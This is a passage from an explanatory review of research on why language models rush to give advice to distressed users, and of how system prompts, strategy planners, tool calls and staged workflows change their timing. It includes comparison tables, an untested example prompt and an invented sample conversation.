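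Comparing the amount of advice in the training text with the amount in models' replies would give better evidence. Bian and colleagues made such a comparison for jobs. Professionals are 10.4% of the world's workers but 52.2% of the mentions of occupations in Google Books, and when models invented characters, 27 to 62% of them were professionals. Advice is plausibly overrepresented in the same way, because listening quietly to a friend leaves no text behind, unlike writing a self-help page. However, none of these studies counted advice in the training text, so this explanation rests on analogy. It would look much weaker if a base model, shown the same messages as its chat version, gave far less advice.

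### Distress as a problem to solve

A model may also advise because it treats a painful story as a task. The reasoning that models write before they answer provides evidence for this. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on short descriptions of fictional people. Most had symptoms of a condition such as depression or schizophrenia, but one group had only everyday troubles. The models had to reason in a scratchpad and then answer multiple-choice questions, such as how willing they would be to have the person marry into the family.

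The person with everyday troubles sometimes felt worried or a little sad, or slept badly, but was otherwise fine. The models' reasoning often described these feelings as symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, found 18 stigmatising statements in its own reasoning about this group and 40 to 58 in that of the other models in the main comparison. The most common kind treated normal behaviour as a sign of illness. This happened less, but didn't stop, when the researchers no longer told the models to act as therapists.

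Sankar and colleagues conclude that models approach such cases mainly as problems to solve, when it would often be better to withhold judgement, ask a question or say that the feeling is normal. This is their interpretation, since they counted stigma and not advice. The test itself also encouraged problem-solving. The models had to choose an answer and couldn't ask the person anything, although they could choose "do not know". Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, either. (BetterHelp, a company that sells online therapy, funded the study and employed its authors.)

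Even if the interpretation is right, it doesn't explain why models treat distress as a problem. They could have learned this from preference training or from the text they were first trained on. The interpretation also doesn't fit the case of the user who rejected a "huddle script" and still got a list of steps from GPT-5. A model that only misread what people wanted should improve when they say so. If explicit requests to be heard made little difference across many conversations, a trained habit would be a better explanation than a misreading.

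### No silence and no facial cues

A counsellor can nod, wait, or notice that somebody is about to cry. A chat model usually receives only words, and it must reply to every message, so it may write whatever seems useful. Qi found that human counsellors also give fewer minimal responses when they type.

But people can still send brief acknowledgments in a text chat. In Shaikh and colleagues' 2023 study, 12.9% of the human supporters' typed messages only acknowledged what the person had said. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sent such messages only about 1% of the time in the same conversations. The rate was 15.3% for the base version of Llama 7B, and for Mistral 7B it rose from 12.1% to 19.1% after preference training. All of these models had to reply at every turn and none could see a face, so the format can't explain why the GPT models so rarely sent only an acknowledgment.

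The Mistral result also counts against a simple version of the RLHF explanation, because preference training made that model ask fewer questions but made it more likely to send a bare acknowledgement.

The format may still contribute in ways these experiments couldn't detect. Bian and colleagues list missing non-verbal cues and fixed turn-taking among the limitations of their simulated chats, but didn't test the effect of either. A good test would be to give the same model the option to stay silent and see whether it advises less.

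### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported claim is that preference training probably makes some models ask fewer questions. Scoring replies one at a time is a convincing explanation, because models ask more questions when training also counts later turns. The preference for lists and long replies could then turn one suggestion into several. Models probably learned the basic pattern of comfort followed by advice from human text. The idea that models treat distress as a problem to solve describes the behaviour more than it explains it. The case for the chat format as a main cause is the weakest.

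None of this establishes that RLHF makes models give more advice. To test that directly, researchers would show the same painful messages to a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its preference-tuned version, then count the suggestions each made before any exploration. No published study appears to have done this, so the RLHF explanation remains plausible but inferred. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared many base models with their later versions and found that the base models matched human behaviour better in almost every case. But it didn't examine advice, and people often advise too soon, so a model that became less like them could give more advice or less.

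A base model may not reply to a message at all, so researchers running this test would first have to show it examples of supportive conversations. If the supporters in those examples gave a lot of advice, the base model would probably do the same, and the comparison would reflect the examples more than the training. Repeating the test with several sets of examples, some full of questions and others full of suggestions, would show how much of the advice came from the examples and how much from the training.

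## Writing a prompt that slows the model down

A developer can try to slow a model down without knowing why it rushes to solutions. The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, and several experiments show that new instructions can make a model advise less or ask more. But models follow some of these instructions better than others, and a prompt that forbids advice can make replies worse.

### Adding one instruction

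Chiu and colleagues ran an early test on their four models from 2023 or before, all of which did more problem-solving than human therapists. They added one instruction at a time to their original therapist prompt. One was to "focus less on offering possible solutions to client's problem", another was to ask more questions so that clients could describe their experiences, and a third was to do less normalising, a category that includes validation, sympathy and reassurance. The table shows the share of messages with each behaviour before and after the relevant instruction.

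| Model | Problem-solving | Questions about experiences | Normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.6% → 26.5% | 29.9% → 57.0% | 21.9% → 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.1% → 39.2% | 31.4% → 43.9% | 21.9% → 20.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.3% → 20.2% | 48.0% → 46.5% | 9.6% → 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.0% → 12.4% | 40.1% → 32.3% | 13.7% → 4.7% |

(The starting rates for problem-solving are lower than in the earlier table, probably because that one combined two kinds of test.)

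Only GPT-4 followed all three instructions. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but hardly cut back on anything. The Llama models cut back readily, but they didn't ask more questions. GPT-4's new rate of problem-solving was close to the good therapists' 21.2%, but it now asked about experiences more often than they did (57.0% compared with 48.9%). The smaller Llama did less problem-solving than the good therapists. The researchers didn't check whether any of the models' cuts removed advice that a client needed.

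No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, to support simulated people in three settings: motivational interviewing, counselling and peer support. In each setting, *AROMA* compared three approaches, with 30 conversations for each. The first was a plain prompt with a role and an instruction to respond with empathy. The second added instructions to reflect often and to vary the approach, sometimes asking, summarising or offering direction. In the third, the model received a new instruction before every reply, drawn at random but weighted by what human supporters tend to do at that point.

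The researchers then measured how much the model's mix of moves differed from that of human supporters. The detailed prompt narrowed the gap in counselling and peer support, but apparently not in motivational interviewing. With the turn-by-turn instructions, the gap was 70 to 85% smaller than with the plain prompt. Part of that reduction was built in, because the instructions came from the same human pattern used to measure the gap. A human-like mix also doesn't prove that each move came at the right moment. But DeepSeek-V3 could evidently make the moves when instructed to, so with the detailed prompt it probably struggled to decide when to make them.

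### A fixed order of reflections and questions

A prompt can also set the order of the model's replies. In *Evaluating AI Counseling in Japanese*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) compared a structured prompt with the single sentence "You are a supportive and encouraging counselor". The structured prompt required the model to paraphrase the client's message in one sentence, adding a new nuance, and wait for an answer, then do the same with that answer. Only then could it ask a question, taken from a list of seven that began with what troubled the client most and ended with a first step. It also had to avoid advice as far as possible and label any it gave as an opinion that the client could ignore.

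The researchers tried both prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and the structured one on Claude 3 Opus. In April 2024, each of these three versions counselled six simulated clients with problems at work, all played by Claude 3 Opus. Fifteen experts then rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

| Average expert rating | GPT-4 Turbo, one sentence | GPT-4 Turbo, structured | Claude 3 Opus, structured |
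|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.18 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| Partnership with the client | 2.08 | 3.20 | 2.99 |
| Encouraging talk of change | 2.51 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Not reinforcing arguments against change | 2.88 | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| Overall | 2.38 | 3.22 | 3.28 |

The structured prompt improved every score, and the two models that used it didn't differ reliably. The experiment can't show which part of the prompt helped, because it changed the reflections, questions and advice together. The one-sentence prompt was also a weak baseline.

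Scores just above 3 leave plenty of room for improvement. The experts still found too much advice, and they described GPT-4 Turbo's structured conversations as monotonous and mechanical. The prompt probably caused some of this stiffness, since it required the model to ask all seven questions even if it already had the answers. A model that followed the cycle exactly would write at least 15 replies before asking about immediate steps, which is too slow for someone with an urgent deadline. The simulated clients were unlikely to object because they tended to accept every suggestion, and the experts gave them only 4.7 out of 10 for naturalness.

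The study also shows a risk in using an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, to choose between prompts. OpenAI's o3 gave GPT-4 Turbo an overall score of 4.64 with the one-sentence prompt and 3.98 with the structured one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored the one-sentence version higher, by 4.92 to 4.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both a perfect 5. A developer who trusted those scores could have kept the prompt that the experts liked least. But all three judges scored the structured prompt higher on partnership, as the experts did.

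### A prompt revised with clinicians

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Mahmood, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes MIBot, which uses GPT-4o to talk with smokers who are unsure about quitting. The first prompt contained little more than instructions to use motivational interviewing and greet the client by name. To let clinicians find the prompt's faults, the team tested each version on a simulated smoker and on colleagues playing smokers, then met to read the transcripts and rewrite the prompt.

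The clinicians objected that the chatbot's replies were too long and that it sometimes assumed how much the client smoked. It also brought up smoking before building rapport. The clinicians were especially concerned about planning too early, which can drive a client away from change.

The final prompt therefore told the model to keep replies short, not to talk more than the client, and to give no advice without permission. It also said, "You don't know anything about the client's nicotine use yet." Before planning, the model had to ask whether the client wanted to discuss anything else, sum up the conversation, and ask permission to move on. If the client seemed defensive or hesitant, it had to go back to exploring.

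The team tested MIBot on 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, most of whom doubted that they could quit. A week after one conversation, their average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. About 60% had become more confident, and 14% had become less confident. Their readiness to quit didn't change reliably. They rated the chatbot's empathy at 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. Helping them make a plan was one of its weaker points, perhaps because it had been told to delay planning.

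An automated check found that 98% of MIBot's statements were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in high-quality human sessions. But the check counted every question as consistent, so a chatbot that only asked questions would have scored 100%. MIBot made 1.3 reflections per question, compared with 2.3 in the human sessions.

The study had no control group, and the team never tested the first prompt on real smokers. The gain in confidence could therefore have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about smoking, or from the smokers' wish to please the researchers who were paying them. A second copy of GPT-4o also checked each reply and could have it rewritten if it seemed harmful, so MIBot didn't rely on its prompt alone. The team found faults by reading whole conversations together with clinicians, and this method may be more useful to other developers than the results.

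### Therapy prompts that didn't prevent the problem

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* that careful prompts can still fail. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote and refined prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors tested the prompts by acting as clients in 110 sessions with several models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts.

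The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, several of which involve premature advice. One psychologist said the chatbot "imposed solutions without asking for additional context", and a peer counsellor complained that it kept offering advice nobody needed. Its long replies made sessions feel like lectures. In one session, a client from the Global South described breaking their family's rules and feeling sad about hurting their mother. The chatbot replied that other people's actions don't define a person's worth, which had little to do with the client's guilt.

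The chatbots also made the opposite errors. When a client said that her father seemed to wish she had never been born, the chatbot called this a heavy burden and never questioned the belief. When another client wrote, "days like this i feel lonely. it's too depressing", the chatbot answered that it couldn't provide the help they needed and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted, but gave no crisis number.

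Iftikhar and colleagues didn't count how often these things happened or compare the chatbots with unprompted ones, so their study can't show whether the prompts helped. The prompts may even have encouraged haste, because a model told to deliver a therapy has techniques to apply. One chatbot kept labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking".

### What happens when a prompt forbids advice

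The most direct way to slow a model down is to forbid advice in the prompt. In *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 1.5 4B) answer 5,000 posts by people caring for someone with dementia. A "Listen" prompt told the models to reflect the situation and the main feeling, ask one open question, and offer no advice or interpretation. A "Coach" prompt told them to give one immediate action and a few later steps, and a default prompt told them only to be helpful.

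When 125 people rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5, Coach averaged 3.81, the default 3.68 and Listen 3.10. Listen came last on all seven qualities, including emotional support, where it scored 3.12 compared with the default's 3.53. A "Relate" prompt scored highest for emotional support, at 3.83. Its instructions were to name the feeling, connect it to the caregiver's situation and offer realistic reassurance.

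Forbidding advice didn't reliably make replies safer either. Goel and colleagues used another model to check the replies for risks such as inattention and inaccurate information. On posts that sought both information and emotional support, the Listen prompt roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's risk score but more than halved Llama's.

The raters weren't caregivers, and they judged single replies, which tends to undervalue questions. But the low scores aren't surprising, because about 78% of the posts sought information, only 17% sought emotional support alone, and the Listen prompt made no exception for people who wanted an answer.

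### A prompt to start from

These results suggest that a prompt should tell the model when to give advice as well as when to wait. Here is an illustration, which nobody has tested:

> When someone describes a painful situation, work out whether they want to be heard, to think it through, or to get advice. Respond to one specific detail of what they said. Ask at most one question per reply, and only if the answer would change what you say next. Stay under 60 words, without lists, unless they ask for more. Give advice only if they ask for it or say yes when you offer. If someone could be in danger, or has a deadline within hours, ignore these limits and plainly state the most important step first. When they want an answer, give your best one instead of asking more questions, and note anything it depends on.

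The model should first work out what kind of help the person wants, because the rest of the reply depends on it. If the message makes this obvious, the model doesn't need to ask.

A prompt can ask the model to mention one specific detail from the person's message. Unlike a stock phrase, a detail shows what the model has understood and lets the person correct it. One is enough, since a full summary takes up space and mostly repeats what the person just wrote.

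The prompt limits the model to one question because someone who receives three has to choose one or write a long reply. It also requires that the answer matter, to discourage questions that only keep the conversation going.

**Length.** The models that Fonseca and colleagues tested wrote hundreds of words per reply. A sixty-word limit leaves room for a detail and a question but not for a plan, though the exact number is a guess. MIBot's rule of not talking more than the client adapts better to each person, but it works badly when somebody types six words and needs a sixty-word reply.

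**Advice by request or permission.** The prompt can tell the model to give advice only when the person asks for it or agrees to hear it, a practice that comes from motivational interviewing. An offer of advice is easier to turn down than a suggestion, because the person doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the advice.

Without an exception for danger and deadlines, the prompt's limits on length and advice could stop the model from telling a frightened person to call for help. Besides this one-sentence exception, a real product needs a tested crisis procedure and the right local phone numbers.

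A prompt should tell the model to stop asking questions and give an answer when the person wants one, even if more information would help. The model can state what the answer depends on instead of asking again.

The prompt does nothing to prevent the excessive agreement that Iftikhar and colleagues found. A developer could add the line "Don't just agree with them" from *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models judge social conflicts as they learn more about them. *BayesBench* also told the model to ask questions, reflect back what it heard and point out things the person might be missing, to keep it talking instead of drafting solutions.

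### The prompt in a five-turn conversation

Suppose the person who lost a job sends the same message to a chatbot with this prompt. The message contains no request, so the chatbot mentions a detail from it and asks what would help: "You've kept leaving at eight for a week so nobody would know. Do you want to talk about what that's been like, or are you trying to decide something?"

An unsure user writes, "My wife asked how work was last night and I said 'busy'. I've never lied to her before." The chatbot could suggest honesty, but the user hasn't yet said what they might lose by telling her the truth, so it asks, "So last night was the first time you'd lied to her. What were you afraid would happen if you told her?"

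"She'd be nice about it," the writer says. "But she'd tell her dad, and he's the one who got me the job." This changes the problem and gives the chatbot something useful to suggest. The writer still hasn't asked for advice, so the chatbot checks before giving any: "It sounds as if you dread her father finding out more than you dread telling her. I have an idea for how to tell her without him hearing straight away. Would you like it?"

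The writer says, "Maybe. I also have to claim unemployment, and the form closes at midnight." The exception for deadlines now applies, so the chatbot drops the offer: "Open the form now and find your ID, your last payslip and the letter ending your job. If something's missing, check whether you can add it later. The talk with your wife can wait until the form's in."

An hour later the writer returns. "It's in. How do I tell her? Please just tell me, no more questions." The chatbot answers, "Don't leave at eight tomorrow. Tell her over breakfast: 'I lost my job last week and I was too ashamed to say.' Then ask her to let you tell her dad yourself. If she might find that hard to keep from him, call him the same day."

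The early questions improved this advice. "Tell your family tonight" would have sent the news straight to the father-in-law, whom the first message didn't mention. But the example, including the chatbot's replies, is invented, so it shows what the prompt is meant to produce rather than what a model would do with it. A real person might have given up after the second question, or wondered why the chatbot didn't share its idea in the third reply.

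### A sentence that users can type

People who use an ordinary chatbot can't usually see its system prompt, but they can put a shorter version in their first message:

> I'd like to talk this through before getting advice. Please keep your replies short, ask one question at a time, and don't make suggestions until I ask, unless something is urgent.

It may need repeating, since GPT-5 gave one user a list even after he had objected.

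Saying more about the situation may also help. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested mental health support over a longer period and found that about 21% of an assistant's recommendations came too early. That rate typically fell by three to six percentage points when the user brought up the crisis.

Making users responsible for fixing the problem would be unfair, though. One of the peer counsellors who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues could redirect a chatbot when it made mistakes, but only because of their training. Someone who has never had good support may not realise that a list of six suggestions came too soon.

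### How these prompts fail

A model told to be specific can still offer stock sympathy by dropping a detail into a formula, as in "It sounds like leaving at eight every day has been really hard." Mahmood and colleagues banned openings such as "It sounds like" and "It feels like", but a model can always use another formula. The experts in the Japanese study similarly noticed that the structured prompt produced many reflections that were only superficial paraphrases. A developer can check for this by asking whether a sentence adds anything to what the person wrote.

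Limiting each reply to one question doesn't prevent interrogation either, since ten replies with one question each still feel like an interview. In the invented conversation, the first three replies all end with a question, which may already be too many. Ting and colleagues also compared human and AI supporters across a large collection of conversations and found that an AI supporter's odds of reflecting what the person had said, rather than asking about it, were about a tenth of a human's. In conversations between two models, one exploring turn led to another 58% of the time, compared with 46% between two people.

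The AI supporters in that collection were also less likely than people to give direction, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that chatbots give too much advice. Many of them were counselling chatbots or simulated counsellors, so their instructions may have led them to ask too many questions instead. A developer could require the model to follow every two replies that contain a question with at least one that doesn't.

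Some models may apply the restriction on advice too literally. "I don't know how to tell her" is probably a request for help, but a cautious model could just reflect the feeling back. In three of the simulated situations in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, the assistant's timing was right about 79% of the time, and the situations with less premature advice had more late advice. A low rate of premature advice therefore isn't a sufficient goal. Tests of a prompt should also include plain requests, such as "How do I word this email?", and count replying with a question as a failure unless the user's answer is essential.

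Finally, a model may return to lists as the conversation grows. One plausible explanation, which the experiments here didn't test, is that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model reads, and any earlier list can serve as an example for the next reply. Ting and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 drifted away from the human pattern late in its 20-reply conversations, even with a new instruction every time. Repeating the most important rules just before the person's latest message may help. The developer should also read the fifteenth reply as carefully as the first, especially after the person has asked for one list and gone back to talking.

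## Choosing the next move before writing the reply

A system prompt states the rules once and leaves the model to decide when each one applies. DeepSeek-V3 seemed to do this poorly in Ting and colleagues' tests. Some researchers therefore have the system first pick a support strategy based on the conversation so far, then write a reply that carries it out.

For the person who lost a job and hasn't told their family, the system might first produce only the word "question". The model then receives the conversation again, along with that word and its definition, and writes "What has this week been like?" One model can do both steps, or a separate strategy planner can choose the label. Either way, the developer can log and count the labels, and overrule one before the user sees a reply.

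### Measuring a model's favourite strategies

Kang, Kim and colleagues studied this design in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (2024), using ESConv and its eight strategies. They stopped ESConv conversations at 4,833 points and asked each model to choose the next strategy and write the reply. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the study's measures. The table shows how often each model chose four of the strategies. "ChatGPT" refers to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

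| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both chose reassurance at least 60% of the time and almost never asked a question. ChatGPT made suggestions less often than people did, and GPT-4 only slightly more often. Their main fault was therefore comforting people before exploring the problem, rather than giving advice too early. This fits the wider pattern that models mostly comfort when limited to one strategy.

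Kang and colleagues measure proficiency, preference and preference bias. Proficiency is how well the model's choices match the human supporters', scored out of 100 using macro-F1, which counts every strategy equally. Preference is how strongly the model leans towards a strategy when it disagrees with the human. If the human asked a question and the model chose reassurance, that counts as a win for reassurance over question. The researchers turn these wins and losses into a score for each strategy using the Bradley-Terry method, a standard way to rank chess players, and scale the eight scores to average 1. If reassurance scores 4.5 and question scores 0.5, the model picks reassurance in about nine of every ten disagreements between the two.

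Preference bias, or B, is the standard deviation of the eight scores:

`B = √( [(p₁ − 1)² + (p₂ − 1)² + … + (p₈ − 1)²] / 8 )`

Suppose one strategy scores 4.5 and the other seven score 0.5 each. The squared distances from the average of 1 are 12.25 for the first strategy and 0.25 for each of the others, which add up to 14. Dividing by eight gives 1.75, and B is the square root of that, about 1.32. If four strategies score 1.36 and four score 0.64, every score is 0.36 from the average, so B is 0.36. ChatGPT was close to the first example. It scored 4.49 for reassurance and 0.12 for questions, and its B was 1.38.

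A program can have a low B and still choose strategies badly. If it drew them at random, in the same proportions as the human supporters, its B would be near zero because its mistakes would balance out, but it would still ask questions at the wrong moments.

### What reduced the bias

Kang and colleagues then tried six remedies on ChatGPT. Three relied on the model alone. It revised its first reply, wrote feedback on that reply before revising it (self-refinement), or described the user's state before choosing a strategy (emotional chain-of-thought). The other three gave it outside help from a commonsense knowledge model's inferences, four example conversations, or a strategy planner. The planner was a small Llama 2 7B model they had trained on other ESConv conversations.

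| Method | B | Proficiency | Score in the exploration stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 1.38 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| Revising its own reply | 1.60 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| Self-refinement | 1.53 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Emotional chain-of-thought | 1.56 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Commonsense knowledge | 0.95 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Four examples | 0.82 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| Strategy planner | 0.36 | 21.1 | 22.6 |

The planner did best, especially in the exploration stage, where ChatGPT was weakest. But ChatGPT only wrote the replies in that version, so 0.36 reflects the planner's choices, not a change in ChatGPT. Llama 2 70B had the same B and proficiency with the planner. Adding examples is easier but helps only up to a point. With 16 examples, B rose again, to 1.14, because ChatGPT began to overuse "others", the category that includes pleasantries.

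Human raters also found the planner's replies more satisfying than plain ChatGPT's in 61.1% of comparisons and less satisfying in 25.0%. The percentages behind these figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the comparison may rest on as few as 24 replies. However, raters preferred self-refined replies to plain ones, by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though self-refinement had made the bias worse. Revision may improve a reply's wording while leaving it with the wrong strategy.

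The best evidence for the planner is that it reduced bad replies. Raters gave 16.7% of ChatGPT's plain replies a satisfaction score below 3 out of 5, compared with 17.4% after self-refinement and 8.0% with the planner. When ChatGPT received the strategy the human supporter had used, only 3.8% scored that low. In a separate test, giving ChatGPT the human's strategy raised its average satisfaction score only from 3.94 to 4.06. Choosing a better strategy seems to help more by preventing some poor replies than by improving ordinary ones.

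### Why thinking harder didn't help

A model that checks its own choice uses the same learned preferences that produced the choice, so if it favours reassurance, it will probably judge reassurance appropriate again. When Kang and colleagues repeated the revisions several times, ChatGPT's preference for the strategies it already favoured grew stronger, and its preference for the neglected ones weakened.

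Their instructions to add emotional support when revising may have contributed, since reassurance is an obvious way to do that. Emotional chain-of-thought may have had a similar effect, because writing "the user feels ashamed and hopeless" gives the model a reason to comfort the user but no reason to ask what happened. Prompting the model to list what it still didn't know might have led to more questions.

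The result also may not apply to every model. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested self-refinement on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found low bias but no steady gain in accuracy. So self-refinement doesn't always make a model more lopsided, but neither study gives a good reason to rely on it.

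Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, might do better. No published study appears to have repeated Kang and colleagues' experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence is indirect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones in four model families, using questions that tend to provoke biased judgements. The reasoning models could think for up to 8,192 tokens (fragments of text), but they were no less biased than their counterparts in any family, and more thinking didn't reliably reduce any model's bias.

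*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) is closer to emotional support because it tested whether models could work out what other people believe or want. Longer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, and models did best with a moderate amount that varied with the task. They also often started from the listed options and tried to justify one. They did better when they reasoned first and then matched their conclusion to the options. A strategy prompt could similarly have the model work out what the person needs before showing it the list of strategies.

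*The Long Road* measured errors in judgement, not a preference for reassurance. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's initial beliefs can shape the reasoning that follows, which suggests why the two might be related. But a reasoning model may also have learned different preferences in training, so a developer should test its choices directly rather than rely on giving it more time to think.

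### When several moves would be right

The planner's proficiency was only 21 out of 100, though random choice scored about 12 in a related test. Changing the model behind the planner hardly helped. A version built on Mistral 7B scored 21.9, and one built on RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 21.0.

The ceiling is low partly because the score treats one supporter's choice as the only right answer. When someone writes "I lost my job last week", one good supporter might ask about the week and another might reflect the shame. A planner that picks "reflection" gets no credit if the supporter in the dataset asked a question. The score counts this harmless difference as the same kind of error as giving advice far too early.

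Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*, found evidence of this problem. They had models predict a therapist's next strategy and then follow it in a reply. GPT-4's prediction matched the therapist's choice half the time in a dataset with broad categories and 33.6% of the time in one with finer categories. But experts rated GPT-4's predictions as better suited to the conversation than the choices in the original sessions.

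In one example, a client had cut down to five cigarettes a day and said it was going well. The human therapist asked whether the client smoked them at set times. GPT-4 predicted praise followed by a question, and its reply called the client's approach thoughtful and asked whether they wanted to change anything else. GPT-4's prediction was at least partly wrong by the usual scoring, but an expert rated it 5 out of 5 and the therapist's strategy 3.

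The experts also thought that following a strategy made replies fit motivational interviewing better. But the 55 lay raters found GPT-4 less empathetic when it chose a strategy first. On the dataset with broad categories, they gave those replies an average of 3.68 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.94 for its plain replies. Length may explain part of the difference, because in another test a strategy made GPT-4's replies on that dataset less than half as long. Vicuna 13B, a smaller model, scored slightly higher for empathy with a strategy, so planning doesn't always make replies seem less empathetic. The lay raters also saw only single replies, which tends to hide the value of a good question.

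### Making the model commit to a move

*Move by Move* tested much newer models, which used a different move most often. The researchers defined ten therapeutic moves with psychologists, then compared human therapists with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. The models wrote the next turn at each point in transcripts of human sessions, and also led whole sessions with simulated clients.

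The researchers then turned each move into a tool, a function the model can call, like a web search. The model had to call at least one tool before replying. The table shows how often each of five moves appeared, as a share of turns averaged across the three models. "Shared understanding" includes reflection and validation.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions, without → with tools | Models leading sessions, without → with tools |
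|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 43.2% |
| Shared understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% → 36.4% | 44.8% → 49.4% |
| Action planning | 4.3% | 4.9% → 3.6% | 6.7% → 7.1% |
| Skill building | 8.3% | 7.6% → 7.9% | 0.3% → 1.9% |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4% | 0.8% → 1.1% | 2.3% → 4.0% |

Without tools, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists whose sessions they continued. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it limited each reply to two sentences and one move, allowed a reply to be just a question, and instructed the model to explore specifics. The difference from ChatGPT's 1.4% therefore doesn't prove that newer models ask more questions by default. Still, the result shows that a planner designed to add questions could be the wrong remedy for some current systems.

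Without tools, the models' mix of moves differed from the human therapists' by an average of 7.8 percentage points per move. Putting the same definitions in the system prompt reduced this gap only to 7.3 points, while the tools reduced it to 4.2. The tools helped some models much more than others. GPT 5.6 Terra's gap fell from 9.3 to 2.2 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5. The tools also improved individual choices. With four attempts at each turn, at least one matched the human therapist's move 63% of the time, up from 55%.

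Tools may work better than a prompt because they make the model commit to a named move just before writing. They also return text to the model, so some of the effect could come from a timely reminder. Either way, the models improved without further training or a separate planner, which is encouraging for developers and qualifies Kang and colleagues' conclusion that models can't correct their preferences by themselves.

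But the tools did little to reduce advice. When the models led the sessions, action planning rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.1% of turns, and questions barely fell. In one such session, GLM 5.2 proposed or refined plans five times between 53% and 69% of the way through. It suggested a ten-minute sketch, asked when the client could do it, and then moved on to a doctor's call. In another example, a human therapist made a plan and explored for about 55 turns before returning to planning.

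The researchers also warn that a more human mix of moves doesn't establish that the therapy is better. Their human sessions were spoken and mostly used cognitive or behavioural therapy, and a chatbot for grieving people may need a different mix. A developer who uses this method should choose the target mix deliberately instead of copying these percentages.

### A planner that delays suggestions

A planner can change the timing of advice without reducing the total amount. In *SweetieChat*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one model played a person in distress, a "strategy counsellor" picked the next strategy, and GPT-4o wrote the supporter's reply. They first tried GPT-4o as the counsellor in 100 conversations. Even when given definitions and examples of each strategy, it favoured offering hope, reassurance and suggestions, so they replaced it with a Llama 3 8B model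 trained on ESConv.

The new counsellor mostly chose questions early in the conversation and suggestions later. Suggestions made up 20.0% of the supporter's messages, compared with 16.1% in the researchers' version of ESConv. This higher share doesn't show that the planner made premature advice worse, because it doesn't measure when the suggestions came.

A chatbot that times its advice well on average can still get a particular conversation wrong. The researchers trained a chatbot on the results, and a volunteer told it that she had been too busy to take care of things at home, while her boyfriend just lay in bed playing on his phone after work. It held back suggestions for several replies, then asked whether she could raise the matter with him again. She said no. It suggested telling him how she felt without blaming him, and she replied that she had already started calmly. The chatbot had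 waited long enough, but it hadn't found out what she had tried, and it ignored her when she said no.

### A chatbot that moves through stages

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system called Aimi, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to coach people to exercise more. Every session starts in a stage called engaging. After each message, a "stage analyzer" checks whether the conversation has met the goals of the current stage. If it has, the program moves on to focusing, then to evoking the person's own reasons for change, and finally to planning. If the person starts to doubt the goal during planning, the program goes back to evoking. Another call to the model plans the response using strategies that suit the stage, and a further call writes it.

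In early 2025, 18 adults pretended to be inactive and chatted with Aimi, with a newly trained human coach and with a scripted chatbot. An expert in motivational interviewing rated the transcripts and gave both Aimi and the human coach a median overall rating of 4 out of 7. Aimi made 0.84 reflections per question and the human coach 0.62, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable. Participants expressed a wish or plan to change in 91% of their relevant statements to Aimi, compared with 73% to the human coach.

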